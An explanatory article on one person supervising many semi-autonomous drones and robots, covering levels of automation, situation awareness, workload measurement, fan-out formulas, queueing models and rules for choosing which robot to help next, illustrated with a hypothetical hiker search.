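# One person supervising many semi-autonomous robots and drones

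## What a supervisor of many machines does

One person can supervise several robots, drones or driverless vehicles at once if the machines mostly run themselves. The person sets goals, watches progress and steps in when a machine needs a decision or gets into trouble. Software does the moment-to-moment steering. Engineers call this supervisory control, and they write 1:N for one person with N machines. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied it for semi-autonomous underwater vehicles in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*.

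Organisations want one person to supervise many machines mostly because skilled people are scarce and expensive. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni, Mercier and colleagues, 2007) describes the push for one person to control several drones, at a time when the US military's Predator and Shadow drones each needed a crew of two. Safety is another reason, because supervisors often have to work near the danger that their robots are exploring. *Workload, awareness and automation in multiple-robot supervision* (Wong and Seet, 2017) notes that fire chiefs at the World Trade Center site in 2001 wanted as few people there as possible. In civil use, ASSURE (2021), a US research alliance for drone safety, expects benefits in parcel delivery, farming, wildfire response and infrastructure inspection.

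### One minute with six drones

In a hypothetical search for a missing hiker, a supervisor watches a map on one screen and camera images on another while six drones fly parallel lanes over a valley. At 14:20 Drone 4 stops in front of a stand of trees because its software finds no clear path. Drones 2 and 5 each flag a warm shape on their thermal cameras. Then a ranger radios that a walker saw the hiker an hour ago on a ridge outside the search area. Drones 1, 3 and 6 keep flying their lanes.

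In that minute, the supervisor does the four recurring jobs of this work. Monitoring means watching the machines that have reported nothing. Drones 1, 3 and 6 are probably fine, but one could have a smeared lens. Answering alerts means deciding whether each warm shape is a person, a deer or a rock in the sun. Repairing a failure means finding out why Drone 4 stopped and getting it moving again. Revising the plan means deciding whether the ridge now matters more than the valley, and which drones to send there.

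Suppose that each of the two sightings takes 20 seconds to check, the stuck drone 40 seconds and a new search pattern two minutes. These figures are invented but plausible. That is 200 seconds of work arriving within 60 seconds, so something has to wait whatever the supervisor does first. The supervisor may well spend no time on monitoring, since nothing prompts them to check a drone that looks healthy. Cummings and colleagues describe the same problem in drone crews, where checking the health of the aircraft becomes a distant second priority once the operator is busy with another task.

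Researchers have divided the work in other ways. The engineer Thomas Sheridan gives the supervisor five roles, in this order: planning, instructing the machine, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from the outcome (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010, *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles*). Another of his lists, published by HFES, the professional society for human factors research, usefully adds diagnosis before intervention, since the supervisor has to know what is wrong with Drone 4 before trying to fix it. The four jobs cover the part of Sheridan's sequence that happens while the machines are out. Planning before launch still affects those jobs, because drones sent out with poor instructions need more watching and more rescuing.

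### Two loops, most of them open

*Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007) describes supervision as two control loops. The lower loop runs between the robot and the world. The robot combines its latest instructions with what its sensors pick up, acts through its motors, and senses again. The upper loop runs between the person and the robot. The person interprets the status and camera images shown on the interface, then uses the interface to send new instructions.

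The lower loop runs continuously, while the upper loop runs only now and then, even with a single robot, which distinguishes supervisory control from flying by hand. Cummings and Mitchell's *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* uses a definition in which a person monitors a complex system and intervenes intermittently through an automated agent. Between interventions, the person has time for other work, including supervising other robots.

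A person supervising six drones has six upper loops to close. To close the loop with Drone 4, she has to orient herself to its situation, decide what it should do and enter the command. The time this takes is the interaction time, and the other five loops stay open while it lasts. If she divides an hour evenly among the drones, each gets ten minutes of attention and runs on its own for fifty. In practice each gets less attention, because choosing the next drone also takes time. The drones' performance therefore depends heavily on neglect time, which is how long a robot can run without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Estimates of fan-out, the number of similar robots that one person can manage effectively, start from interaction time and neglect time.

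Crandall and Cummings assume that the robots do independent tasks, which is only roughly true in the hiker search. If Drone 4 stays stuck, another drone has to search its lane, so one open loop can create work in another.

The machine's side of the job also has layers, which Cummings and colleagues draw as nested loops for a drone. The innermost loop keeps the aircraft in stable flight. The next handles navigation, which covers waypoints, arrival times and no-fly zones. The outermost is the mission itself, which means reading the sensors and deciding how to respond. If an inner loop fails, the loops outside it fail too. For example, a drone that can't stay in the air can't search a valley. Cummings and Mitchell therefore hold that the innermost loop must be fully automatic before one person can control several drones. A supervisor who has to hand-fly one aircraft has little attention left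 for its camera, and even less for other aircraft.

### Levels of automation, approval and veto

"Semi-autonomous" covers many degrees of autonomy, which researchers usually specify with a ten-level scale that originated with Sheridan and Verplank. The wording below follows Chen and colleagues' version.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the person decides and acts |
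| 2 | Lists the full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person as necessary |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own rules call for it |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, and ignores the person |

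A single level of automation rarely describes a whole system. Drone 4 might stay balanced in the air at level 10, propose a detour at level 5 and leave the search plan to the supervisor at level 1. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore separate four stages that designers can automate to different degrees: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A drone may be very good at spotting warm shapes but leave the supervisor to decide what to do about them.

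For a supervisor of many machines, the step from level 5 to level 6 matters more than any other on the scale because it changes what a machine does when she is looking elsewhere. At level 5, which researchers call management by consent, Drone 4 shows its detour and waits in place until the supervisor clicks "approve". At level 6, management by exception, it shows the detour with a countdown and flies it unless she objects.

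Giving consent takes up the supervisor's time. If each of the six drones asks for approval every two minutes and a proper check takes 20 seconds, the six checks fill the whole two minutes. The supervisor then has to let drones wait or approve requests without checking them.

Exception removes the queue, but the supervisor's silence then counts as agreement. If she spends 40 seconds on a sighting, she can miss a 15-second veto window entirely. Even when she sees it, she may let the action through because the software is usually right. Automation bias means following a machine's recommendation when the available evidence shows it to be wrong, and Cummings and colleagues think a veto scheme makes this more likely. They accept that exception can suit a time-critical job such as shutting down a reactor, but consider it dangerous in military command, where the situation is far less certain.

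During the Iraq war, the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. Patriot was working by exception, meaning it would fire unless its operators vetoed within about 15 seconds. The displays were confusing and often wrong, and the operators said they lacked training, so it is hard to say how much the veto rule was to blame. Still, 15 seconds with a misleading screen seems to give operators very little control, whatever the nominal level of human control.

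### Situation awareness

Supervisors need situation awareness, the usual term for knowing what is going on. In the standard account, the human factors researcher Mica Endsley divides it into three levels: perception, comprehension and projection. Green, Armstrong and Mantua (2023), in *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing*, illustrate them with an air traffic controller, who perceives where the aircraft are, comprehends where they are heading and how the weather affects them, and projects whether two of them will meet. For the drone supervisor, perception is noticing that Drone 4 has stopped. Comprehension is realising that its lane includes the only gully where a hurt hiker could shelter. Projection is seeing that its battery will force it to return in nine minutes, before it has searched the gully.

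A supervisor of several machines also needs awareness at two scales. Wong and Seet, drawing on earlier work on human–robot teams, separate awareness of the robots (where each one is, what it is doing, what surrounds it) from awareness of the mission and its progress. A supervisor can have one without the other. Someone studying Drone 2's thermal image, for example, may know that hillside in detail but not realize that half the valley is still unsearched.

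Situation awareness is hard to measure because it is in the operator's head. The most direct method is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), in which the experimenter stops the simulation at a random moment, hides the information and asks questions such as which drone has the least battery or which will finish its lane first. The score is the share of correct answers. The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) leaves the simulation running. The operator gets a signal that a question is waiting and accepts it when she has a quiet moment, and the experimenter times her correct answers. To develop good questions for either method, Green and colleagues recommend interviewing experts about the operator's goals and the facts each decision requires. Researchers mostly use both methods in simulators because they interrupt the work.

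Asking people to rate their own awareness is much easier. In the best-known questionnaire, the Situational Awareness Rating Technique (SART), operators rate how well they understood the situation, how much attention it demanded and how much attention they had to give. Critics object that the last two are about workload. A more basic problem is that an operator who missed a drone drifting off course does not know she missed it, so she may rate her awareness highly.

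Researchers can also infer awareness from behaviour, such as how long the supervisor takes to react to a stopped drone. This doesn't interrupt the supervisor, but it measures awareness only indirectly. Good awareness makes good decisions more likely but doesn't guarantee them, and a supervisor who understands the search poorly can still find a missing hiker by luck.

### Workload

Workload is the mental effort a task demands of a person. Researchers have not agreed on an exact definition, but Wong and Seet note that the existing definitions share the assumption that people have a limited capacity for perceiving things and choosing responses. The more of this capacity a task uses, the higher the workload.

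The standard measure is a questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index or NASA-TLX, which Sandra Hart of NASA's Ames Research Center developed in the 1980s. It has six scales. Mental, physical and temporal demand describe what the task imposes, while effort, performance and frustration describe how the person got on with it. The manual from NASA sets out two steps. The person rates each scale on a line with 20 intervals, which gives a number from 0 to 100. She also goes through all 15 possible pairs of scales and picks, each time, the one that contributed more to the workload of the task. The number of times she picks a scale is its weight, from 0 to 5, and the 15 choices make the weights add up to 15. The overall score is

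workload = (sum of each rating × its weight) / 15.

This example uses invented numbers to show how the supervisor might fill it in after the hiker search. A high number on the performance scale means a poor result.

| Scale | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 4 | 320 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | 90 | 5 | 450 |
| Performance | 40 | 2 | 80 |
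| Effort | 70 | 3 | 210 |
| Frustration | 60 | 1 | 60 |
| Total | | 15 | 1,120 |

Her score is 1,120 / 15, or about 75. A plain average of the six ratings gives 58, because it counts physical work, which the task barely involved, as heavily as time pressure, which was the main burden. Some researchers skip the weights to save time, but *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) argues for keeping them, in a more compact form if necessary. Anyone comparing scores across experiments should check which version each one used.

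A questionnaire at the end of a shift can also miss brief spikes in workload, such as one terrible minute in a calm half-hour. A secondary task measures workload throughout the shift. The supervisor gets a small extra job, such as answering messages, and slower answers suggest that the drones are taking up more of her capacity. The extra job can itself add to the load, so it helps to choose one that is already part of the work. Cummings and Mitchell used a chat box because military controllers already communicate by chat. Heart rate, eye movements and other bodily signals give a continuous record without any questions, but the equipment is expensive and the link between the signals and the supervisor's state of mind is not fully understood.

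Workload and awareness need separate measures because a supervisor may be busy and still know exactly what state every machine is in, or have nothing to do and have stopped checking on them.

### What can go wrong

Most of the dangers arise because the drones compete for one person's attention. Each time the supervisor switches drones, she has to rebuild her picture of one she last looked at several minutes ago. Wong and Seet point out that this constant rebuilding, on top of keeping every robot's status in mind, makes the job different in kind from supervising one robot. When her picture is out of date, she notices problems later, takes longer to identify them, and is more likely to make mistakes.

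Operators can also attend to the wrong control loop. Cummings and colleagues link numerous Predator crashes to operators who were overloaded, or who focused on the outer loops when the inner loops needed attention. A warm shape on a thermal camera is more interesting than an altitude reading, so an operator could easily stare at it for too long.

More automation is the natural remedy, and one person cannot supervise many machines without a good deal of it. But Parasuraman and colleagues argue that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. A supervisor who no longer flies the drones has to watch them instead, which is also tiring and encourages complacency. Her manual skill fades too. If Drone 4's autopilot fails after a year of trouble-free searches, she has to bring it home by hand without having flown manually all year, while still supervising five other drones in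 the air.

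## How many robots one person can manage

Suppose each drone in the hiker search has a neglect time of 150 seconds, and the supervisor then needs 30 seconds of interaction time to set it right. When she finishes with Drone 1, she has 150 seconds before it needs her again. In that time she can help five other drones for 30 seconds each. Counting Drone 1, she can manage six drones.

The usual estimate of fan-out turns this reasoning into a formula. With NT for neglect time and IT for interaction time, it is

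FO = NT / IT + 1.

*Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) derives it this way, counting how many interactions fit into one neglect time and adding one for the original robot. *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich) calculates the same quantity from the share of a person's attention that one robot takes up. Each drone here needs 30 seconds out of every 180, or a sixth of the supervisor's attention, so six drones use all of it.

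A designer can raise fan-out by improving either the robot or the interface. The supervisor can manage 11 drones if either better software doubles the neglect time to 300 seconds or a better interface halves the interaction time to 15 seconds.

These figures are upper limits, because a supervisor at her full fan-out has no spare time. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which operators did significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. By that standard, she should supervise four drones, which keep her busy 67% of the time, rather than five, which keep her busy 83% of the time. Simulations by Whetten, Goodrich and Guo also suggest that operators may be more effective below their maximum capacity.

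### Measuring activity instead of neglect

Neglect time is hard to measure. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, first tried putting a simulated robot at a random place in a maze, giving it a random goal and timing how long it ran before it arrived or got stuck. The times were much longer than in real use, where users redirected robots that were heading for a dead end and set short trips because they didn't trust the robots with long ones. The test also didn't account for the time a robot kept moving while its user was still attending to it.

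Olsen and Wood therefore switched to activity time (AT), which runs from a user's command until the robot stops making progress or gets another command. Their version of the formula is

FO = AT / IT.

If a user gives a command every three seconds and each command keeps a robot moving for 15 seconds, five robots are moving at once on average.

The two versions are linked by the overlap (O), which is the share of the interaction time during which the robot is also active:

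AT = O × IT + NT.

If a drone keeps searching the whole time the supervisor is dealing with it, O is 1, and the formula becomes NT / IT + 1. If it hovers until she has finished, O is 0, and the formula becomes NT / IT. In the hiker search, she can manage six drones in the first case and five in the second. Olsen and Wood's example of full overlap is a car, which moves while the driver steers. The driver can hardly neglect it at all, so nobody can drive two. A factory robot does nothing during a day of setup but then runs for months, so its fan-out is very high.

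To test the formula, the experimenters held races in which groups of eight people, competing for cash prizes, used simulated robots to find ten targets in a maze. Each player had 18 robots, far more than anyone was likely to need, and the experimenters measured the average number moving. The robots came in three types with identical controls. The table shows the average fan-out.

| Robot's response to an obstacle | 35% obstacles | 22% obstacles | 35% obstacles, small display |
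|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1.46 | 1.84 | 1.12 |
| Bounces off and tries to get closer to the goal | 2.94 | 3.36 | 2.47 |
| Plans a path around the obstacles it can sense | 5.11 | 9.09 | 3.97 |

Fan-out, the number of robots one person can manage at once, ranged from about one to nine across versions of basically the same game. Smarter robots and emptier mazes raised it, while a low-resolution display that forced players to scroll lowered it.

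The formula itself is harder to test, because most of an interaction happens in the user's head. Olsen and Wood divided activity time by measured fan-out to get what they call interaction effort. If the formula is right, this should be the same for all three robots, since their controls were identical. It was the same, within statistical error, on the large display, but on the small display the robots that stopped at every obstacle took noticeably more effort than the others. Players were barely keeping one of those robots moving and spent most of their time entering commands.

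In another race, the experimenters made the bouncing robots five times faster. Fan-out fell from 4.44 to 1.62, and interaction effort fell from 3.51 to 2.53. Olsen and Wood think interaction effort fell because an interaction includes checking all the robots, choosing one, remembering what it was doing, solving its problem and entering a command. Checking and remembering take longer with more robots. If they are right, interaction time grows with the team, and a fan-out estimate from a small team will be too high for a large one.

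### Time that robots spend waiting

Neither version of the formula allows for robots that need help and aren't getting it. Cummings and Mitchell add three kinds of wait time:

- Interaction wait time (WTI) is the time a robot waits while the supervisor works on its problem. Drone 4 hovers while she plans a detour for it.
- Queuing wait time (WTQ) arises when she is busy with another robot. Drone 5 has a possible sighting, but she is still working on Drone 4's detour.
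- Wait time from lost situation awareness (WTSA) arises when she doesn't know that a robot needs her. Drone 2 has drifted out of its lane, and she hasn't noticed.

Total wait time outside the interaction is the sum of the queuing waits and the waits from lost awareness:

WT = (WTQ₁ + … + WTQₓ) + (WTSA₁ + … + WTSAᵧ).

Here x is the number of queues that build up, and y is the number of periods in which lost awareness causes a wait. The revised fan-out is

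FO = NT / (IT(WTI) + WT) + 1.

The notation IT(WTI) means that interaction time includes the interaction wait, not that the two are multiplied. If each drone in the hiker search spends an extra 20 seconds per cycle waiting for the supervisor, fan-out falls from six to 150 / (30 + 20) + 1 = 4.

Whether the new formula holds depends on what the supervisor is doing during those 20 seconds. If she is looking at a quiet part of the map because she hasn't noticed the problem, each drone effectively takes up 50 seconds of her time. Its full cycle is now 200 seconds, so she can manage four drones, and the new formula follows just as the old one did. But if Drone 5 is waiting because she is helping Drone 4, the formula counts the same seconds twice, once as Drone 4's interaction time and once as Drone 5's wait. The queuing term is therefore better understood as a penalty for leaving robots in a poor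 state. This fits Cummings and Mitchell's description of the result as a conservative upper limit rather than an exact prediction.

In one experiment, 12 people, most of whom had military or flying experience, each supervised four simulated aircraft attacking air defences. Each person did two 30-minute sessions, one with seven events that required replanning and one with 13. The planning software had four versions, each used by three people. The most basic version was a table of times and targets. The most automated one armed and fired weapons by itself unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

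Waits averaged 82 seconds for interaction, 35 seconds for queuing and 264 seconds for lost awareness. Lost awareness accounted for 63% of all waiting in the quieter session and 72% in the busier one. Including wait times lowered the predicted capacity for the busier session by 36% to 67%, depending on the software. The same reduction would cut the six drones in the hiker search to between two and four.

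The smallest drop, 36%, was with the most automated software, which armed and fired weapons for its users but left them to judge whether each strike was appropriate, change routes and replan. Even these users sometimes failed to notice that an aircraft needed help. The worst results came from a version that highlighted upcoming busy periods and suggested ways to avoid them. Its users became so absorbed in adjusting the future schedule that Cummings and Mitchell judged them unable to control even their four aircraft effectively.

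With only three people per version, the exact percentages don't mean much. The experimenters recorded lost awareness whenever an aircraft needed attention and the operator was inactive, so they may have counted time when the operator was thinking without touching the mouse. The figure of 264 seconds may therefore be too high, but it would have to be very wrong for queuing to be the larger problem.

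### Eight minutes in a maze

Crandall and Cummings compared the formulas with what people achieved. Twelve people, ten of them students, used simulated robots to collect objects from an unmapped maze. After eight minutes the maze "blew up" and destroyed any robots still inside. The score was the number of objects brought out minus the number of robots lost.

Players could control only one robot at a time. They dragged an icon to set its destination, and the robot worked out a route, which they could change. When the robot reached an object, the player had to find a particular city on a map of the United States before the robot could pick the object up. This task stood in for examining a camera image. Warning icons showed which robots had arrived somewhere or needed to leave. Each player tried teams of two, four, six and eight robots, then repeated two of those sizes.

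Players collected more objects as the team grew to six robots, and then the number levelled off. Teams of six or eight brought out only about three more objects than teams of two, though they tended to fetch them from deeper in the maze. They also lost more robots than teams of two or four. Some players misjudged how fast the robots moved or how long the map task would take, and others had too many robots in the maze near the end. Counting both gains and losses, Crandall and Cummings put the observed fan-out between four and six.

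They then took measurements from one team size at a time and checked whether four existing methods could predict that range.

| Method | Predicted fan-out |
|---|---|
| Average number of active robots | Rises with the size of the team measured; about 4 from teams of eight |
| NT / IT + 1 | Rises with the size of the team measured; between 4 and 6 from teams of six or eight |
| NT / (IT + WT) + 1 | Fairly steady, but too low |
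| Robot performance with and without attention | 3 from teams of two, four or eight; 5 from teams of six |

The basic formula did badly because neglect time changed with the size of the team. Interaction time differed by only 2.34 seconds between the smallest and largest teams. Players with two robots had time to spare and used it to adjust routes, interrupting robots that could have carried on alone. Players with eight robots sent them on longer trips and left them alone until they arrived. A designer who tested only two robots would therefore wrongly conclude that they needed constant attention.

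Adding wait times made the predictions steadier because waiting also increased in larger teams, which offset the longer neglect times. This supports including wait times, even though the resulting estimate was too low. Players also got worse at choosing which robot to help as the team grew, according to a simulation that estimated the best choice at each moment. The basic formula doesn't account for this decline.

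Crandall and Cummings next built a simulation to predict the number of objects collected and robots lost. It used records of how robots performed with and without attention, which robot the player tended to choose next, and how long the choice took. They ran it 10,000 times for each prediction. The predictions followed the observed trends but showed slightly worse performance. When the records came from two-robot teams, the number of objects predicted for two-robot teams was within the standard error of the observed average.

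That is the easiest case, since the simulation was reproducing the sessions it was built from. Its predictions became less accurate for team sizes further from the one measured, and were least accurate when extrapolated from two robots. Still, the study makes a good case that predicting performance requires measuring how well the supervisor helps a robot, how well the robot copes alone, and how the supervisor divides her attention.

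### Measured limits

Other experiments have found quite different limits. In *Scaling effects in multi-robot control* (2008), Velagapudi, Scerri and colleagues gave people 4, 8 or 12 robots in a search and rescue simulation. People did better with 8 robots than with 4, but worse with 12. Workload rose with every increase, and each robot contributed less as the team grew.

*How search and its subtasks scale in N robots* (Wang, Lewis and colleagues, 2009) used the same team sizes but separated the parts of the job. Some participants steered the robots and looked for victims through their cameras, while others only had to explore as wide an area as possible. The results for people doing the whole job followed the same pattern, with a peak at eight robots. The two studies share several researchers and a very similar task, so together they are weaker evidence than two independent findings would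 be.

*Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2016) describes work with experienced military drone operators in a realistic simulated control room. Five of them first monitored the health of five drones by comparing each drone's readings with a paper checklist. Checking one drone took five minutes, and they couldn't imagine handling a sixth. Putting all the readings on one screen, with warnings for abnormal values, cut the time to two minutes. With one warning icon per drone on a map, the operators could supervise 15 to 17. The same five people tried each design in turn, so practice may explain part of the gain, but a rise from 5 to 15 seems too large for practice to be the main cause.

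Using the drones' cameras was much harder. Ten operators following a moving vehicle through a city kept it locked in view 42% of the time with two linked drones and 31% with one. When they had to guard a building, follow a vehicle and scan a shoreline with three drones, seven of the ten gave up. In a later building-watch task, single operators could manage three drones using tools that made the cameras follow a set pattern or revisit a list of points. Operators with four drones felt lost, and some ignored one of them.

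Porat and colleagues also cite work by Cummings and Guerlain that puts the limit for supervising highly autonomous vehicles at 12.

| Study | Job | Robots per person | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crandall and Cummings | Collecting objects from a maze | 2, 4, 6, 8 | Best at 4 to 6 |
| Velagapudi and colleagues | Search and rescue | 4, 8, 12 | Best at 8 |
| Wang and colleagues | Steering and searching by camera | 4, 8, 12 | Best at 8 |
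| Porat and colleagues | Watching drones' health | 5 to 20 | About 15 |
| Porat and colleagues | Watching and tracking by camera | 1 to 4 | 2, or 3 with extra tools |

The numbers vary mainly because "managing" a drone can involve very different amounts of work. A healthy drone shown as one icon on a map needs only a glance, whereas a camera image of a busy street needs almost continuous attention. In fan-out terms, the camera job has a long interaction time and a very short neglect time. Even within health monitoring, the number of drones per operator fell from about 15 to 10 when operators also had graphs for tracing the source of a fault, because they spent more time investigating.

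Some of the spread in these estimates comes from the team sizes researchers chose. If performance peaks at eight robots in a test of 4, 8 and 12, the true peak could be at six or ten. Rey-Becerra and Wischniewski (2024), in *How Many Robots Is Too Many?*, attribute a fan-out of nine to both Velagapudi's and Wang's groups, but neither group tested nine robots, so this must be an estimate. A true limit of six or seven would fit both search experiments and be only slightly above the range from the maze experiment.

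Researchers also disagree about what counts as reaching the limit. Olsen and Wood counted moving robots, Crandall and Cummings looked at objects gained and robots lost, and Porat and colleagues relied partly on whether operators felt in control. A supervisor can reach these limits at different numbers of robots. In *Human–Robot Interaction Literature Review* (2012), Bray-Miners, Ste-Croix and Morton reviewed 53 publications and found that extra vehicles generally raised workload and lowered situation awareness, but had no consistent effect on performance. That is plausible if an extra robot sometimes gets enough done to make up for the attention it takes.

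Rey-Becerra and Wischniewski found 35 suitable non-military studies. About half compared different numbers of robots, but few looked for the point at which another robot stops helping, and more experiments that did would help. Limits measured in simulation may also be too high. Olsen and Wood's robots could not crash, and the maze robots always had exact position data.

### When the formula's assumptions fail

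The basic formula applies to identical robots. For a mixed team, Crandall and colleagues test whether each robot's neglect time is long enough for the supervisor to help all the others. Suppose she has three of the usual drones and a ground robot that can run alone for 60 seconds and needs 40 seconds of help. Helping the three drones takes 90 seconds, so the ground robot has needed help for 30 seconds by the time she returns, and the team fails the test.

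But the test applies only to a supervisor who helps every other robot before returning to the same one. If she returns to the ground robot after every two drones, it gets help after exactly 60 seconds, and no drone goes unattended for more than 140 seconds. She can manage this team, but with no time to spare. Fan-out therefore depends on the order in which she helps the robots as well as on the robots themselves.

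The robots must also be independent. Crandall and colleagues define this strictly: no robot can do another's job, and no robot's performance depends on another's. The maze robots didn't meet this definition, since they shared a map and any of them could fetch any object. Olsen and Wood's robots weren't independent either when they all started in one corner. They crowded the edge of the explored area, and extra robots had nothing useful to do until the experimenters spread them around the maze. A supervisor might therefore be able to manage ten drones in an area that has enough work for only five.

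Dependence between robots can also help. The operators with two linked drones often used one for a wide view and the other for a close-up, which made the pair more useful than two separate drones. Someone who commands a swarm of 100 robots as a group can exceed any limit that assumes the operator helps robots one at a time.

Even if six drones exactly fit the hiker supervisor's time on average, they will often have to wait for her, because interactions vary a lot in length. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, the average interaction lasted 82 seconds, with a standard deviation of 58. If one of her interactions takes 60 seconds instead of 30, each of the other five drones waits an extra 30 seconds for its turn. A quick interaction doesn't make up for this, because she then has to wait until the next drone is ready for her. Requests that arrive at random make the queues worse.

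Finally, someone has to decide what counts as acceptable performance. Crandall and colleagues show that neglect time and interaction time both depend on this threshold, so changing it changes how many robots one person can manage, even with the same robots and supervisor. If a drone may drift 20 metres from its lane before the supervisor corrects it, it might run alone for 150 seconds, which allows six drones. If she has to correct it at five metres, it might run alone for only 60 seconds, which allows three.

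The right threshold depends on how much harm a lapse does. In the maze, losing a robot cancelled out one collected object, and Crandall and Cummings note that the best team size depends on the relative value of the two. If a robot were worth ten objects, the extra losses in teams of six and eight would outweigh the few extra objects they collected. Waiting is also more dangerous for some machines than others. A drone that can hover safely loses little more than time and battery while its supervisor is busy. Cummings and Mitchell warn that an underwater vehicle that has to surface to communicate may be in serious danger while it waits, so its supervisor should have fewer vehicles than the formula allows.

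## Choosing which robot to attend to next

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, can estimate how much time robots lose when their requests for help arrive at random. The supervisor is the only server, and the robots are customers that keep coming back. Each robot works until it needs help, waits its turn, gets help and returns to work. Engineers call this the machine-repair model because it also describes one mechanic looking after a row of machines.

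### How long robots wait

The six drones in the hiker search now have random neglect and interaction times, averaging 150 seconds and 30 seconds respectively. The model assumes that a drone does nothing useful from the moment it needs help until the supervisor has finished with it. The simplest version also assumes that a working drone is equally likely to need help in any given second, however long it has been running, and that the supervisor is equally likely to finish in any given second.

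Let pₙ be the share of the time that exactly n of the N drones are out of action. Over a long search, this number rises from n − 1 to n as often as it falls back again. It rises when one of the N − n + 1 working drones stops, which each does about once every NT seconds of work. It falls when the supervisor finishes a job, about once every IT seconds. Setting the two rates equal gives

pₙ = pₙ₋₁ × (N − n + 1) × IT / NT.

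Here IT / NT is 0.2. If we give "no drones out of action" a weight of 1, the weights for zero to six drones out of action are 1, 1.2, 1.2, 0.96, 0.58, 0.23 and 0.05. They add up to about 5.21, so the supervisor has no drone to help for 1 / 5.21, or 19%, of the time. She is busy for the other 81%, which is her utilisation (U), the share of her time taken up by tasks that demand action. Watching healthy drones doesn't count towards it.

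The wait follows from the utilisation. A supervisor who never paused would finish a job every 30 seconds, but one who is busy 81% of the time finishes one every 37.1 seconds. With six drones, each drone's turn comes round about every 223 seconds. The drone spends 150 of those seconds working and 30 getting help, which leaves 43 seconds of waiting. In general,

average wait = N × IT / U − NT − IT.

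On average, about four drones are working and two are out of action.

Drones wait 43 seconds for a supervisor who is idle for a fifth of the time because their requests bunch together. Three or more drones are out of action at once for more than a third of the time, and she can't use a quiet minute to work on problems that haven't happened yet. If the timing were perfectly regular, no drone would wait and five would be working on average, so randomness reduces the average number of working drones by about one.

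| Drones | Supervisor's utilisation | Drones working on average | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60% | 3.0 | 19 s |
| 5 | 72% | 3.6 | 30 s |
| 6 | 81% | 4.0 | 43 s |
| 8 | 93% | 4.6 | 78 s |
| 10 | 98% | 4.9 | 126 s |

Going from six drones to eight adds only about 0.6 of a working drone and nearly doubles the wait. On average, no more than five drones can be working, because the supervisor can return at most one to work every 30 seconds and each then works for 150 seconds. Utilisation with four or five drones is lower than the previous section's estimate, which simply divided up her time, because a drone that is waiting can't make another request.

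Real drones would probably wait longer than the table shows, because the model assumes a supervisor who notices every request at once. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, lost awareness caused most of the waiting. This probably outweighs a small error in the other direction, which arises because real interaction times seem to vary a little less than the model assumes. In the model, their standard deviation equals their average, but in the experiment it was clearly smaller.

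Another approach is to prevent requests from bunching. Zanlongo, Abodo and colleagues, in *Multi-robot scheduling and path-planning for non-overlapping operator attention*, plan the robots' movements so that no two need the operator at the same time, while trying to keep the whole job short. This suits needs that a planner can foresee, such as a drone reaching a building that a person has to inspect, but it can't help when a drone detects a warm shape that nobody expected.

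### Which request comes first

When several drones are waiting, the supervisor needs a rule for choosing among them. Suppose she finishes a long repair and finds four requests. Each second of delay carries a penalty of one point for an ordinary drone and six for Drone 3, because the shape on its camera may be the hiker walking out of view.

| Drone | Problem | Time needed | Cost per second of delay |
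|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Needs a new route | 60 s | 1 |
| 2 | Frozen camera | 10 s | 1 |
| 3 | Warm shape moving towards trees | 30 s | 6 |
| 5 | Unsure of its position | 20 s | 1 |

The next table compares four rules. It counts each drone's delay until the supervisor has finished with it. Ties go to the drone that asked first.

| Rule | Order | Average delay | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 88 s | 850 |
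| Shortest job first | 2, 5, 3, 1 | 55 s | 520 |
| Highest cost of delay first | 3, 1, 2, 5 | 85 s | 490 |
| Highest cost per second of work first | 3, 2, 5, 1 | 63 s | 400 |

The supervisor does the same 120 seconds of work under every rule. Shortest job first gives the lowest average delay because a long job at the front delays every job behind it. But it leaves the possible hiker waiting while she fixes a camera and a position error. Under highest cost first, she attends to the possible hiker immediately, but then doing Drone 1's long job before two short ones adds to the average delay.

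To keep the total delay penalty lowest, the operator divides each drone's penalty per unit of delay by the time it needs and attends to the highest score first. Whichever of two neighbouring jobs goes first delays the other by its own duration, so the one with the higher score should go first. This puts Drone 3 first (6 / 30 = 0.2), followed by Drone 2 (0.1), Drone 5 (0.05) and Drone 1 (about 0.02).

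This rule needs good estimates of time and cost, which a supervisor may not have. Like shortest job first, it can also leave Drone 1 waiting indefinitely if short jobs keep arriving. First come, first served needs no estimates and ensures that every drone eventually gets a turn, so it is a reasonable choice when the jobs are similar.

### People's choices against computed ones

In *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control of Multiple Robots*, Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011) used the eight-minute maze game from the previous section to examine how people choose in practice. Sixteen people played with two, four, six and eight robots. Scores were worse with eight robots than with six, although players could have left two robots unused. Three people did this, but most sent too many robots into the maze and then spent the last minute hurrying some of them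 out carrying nothing.

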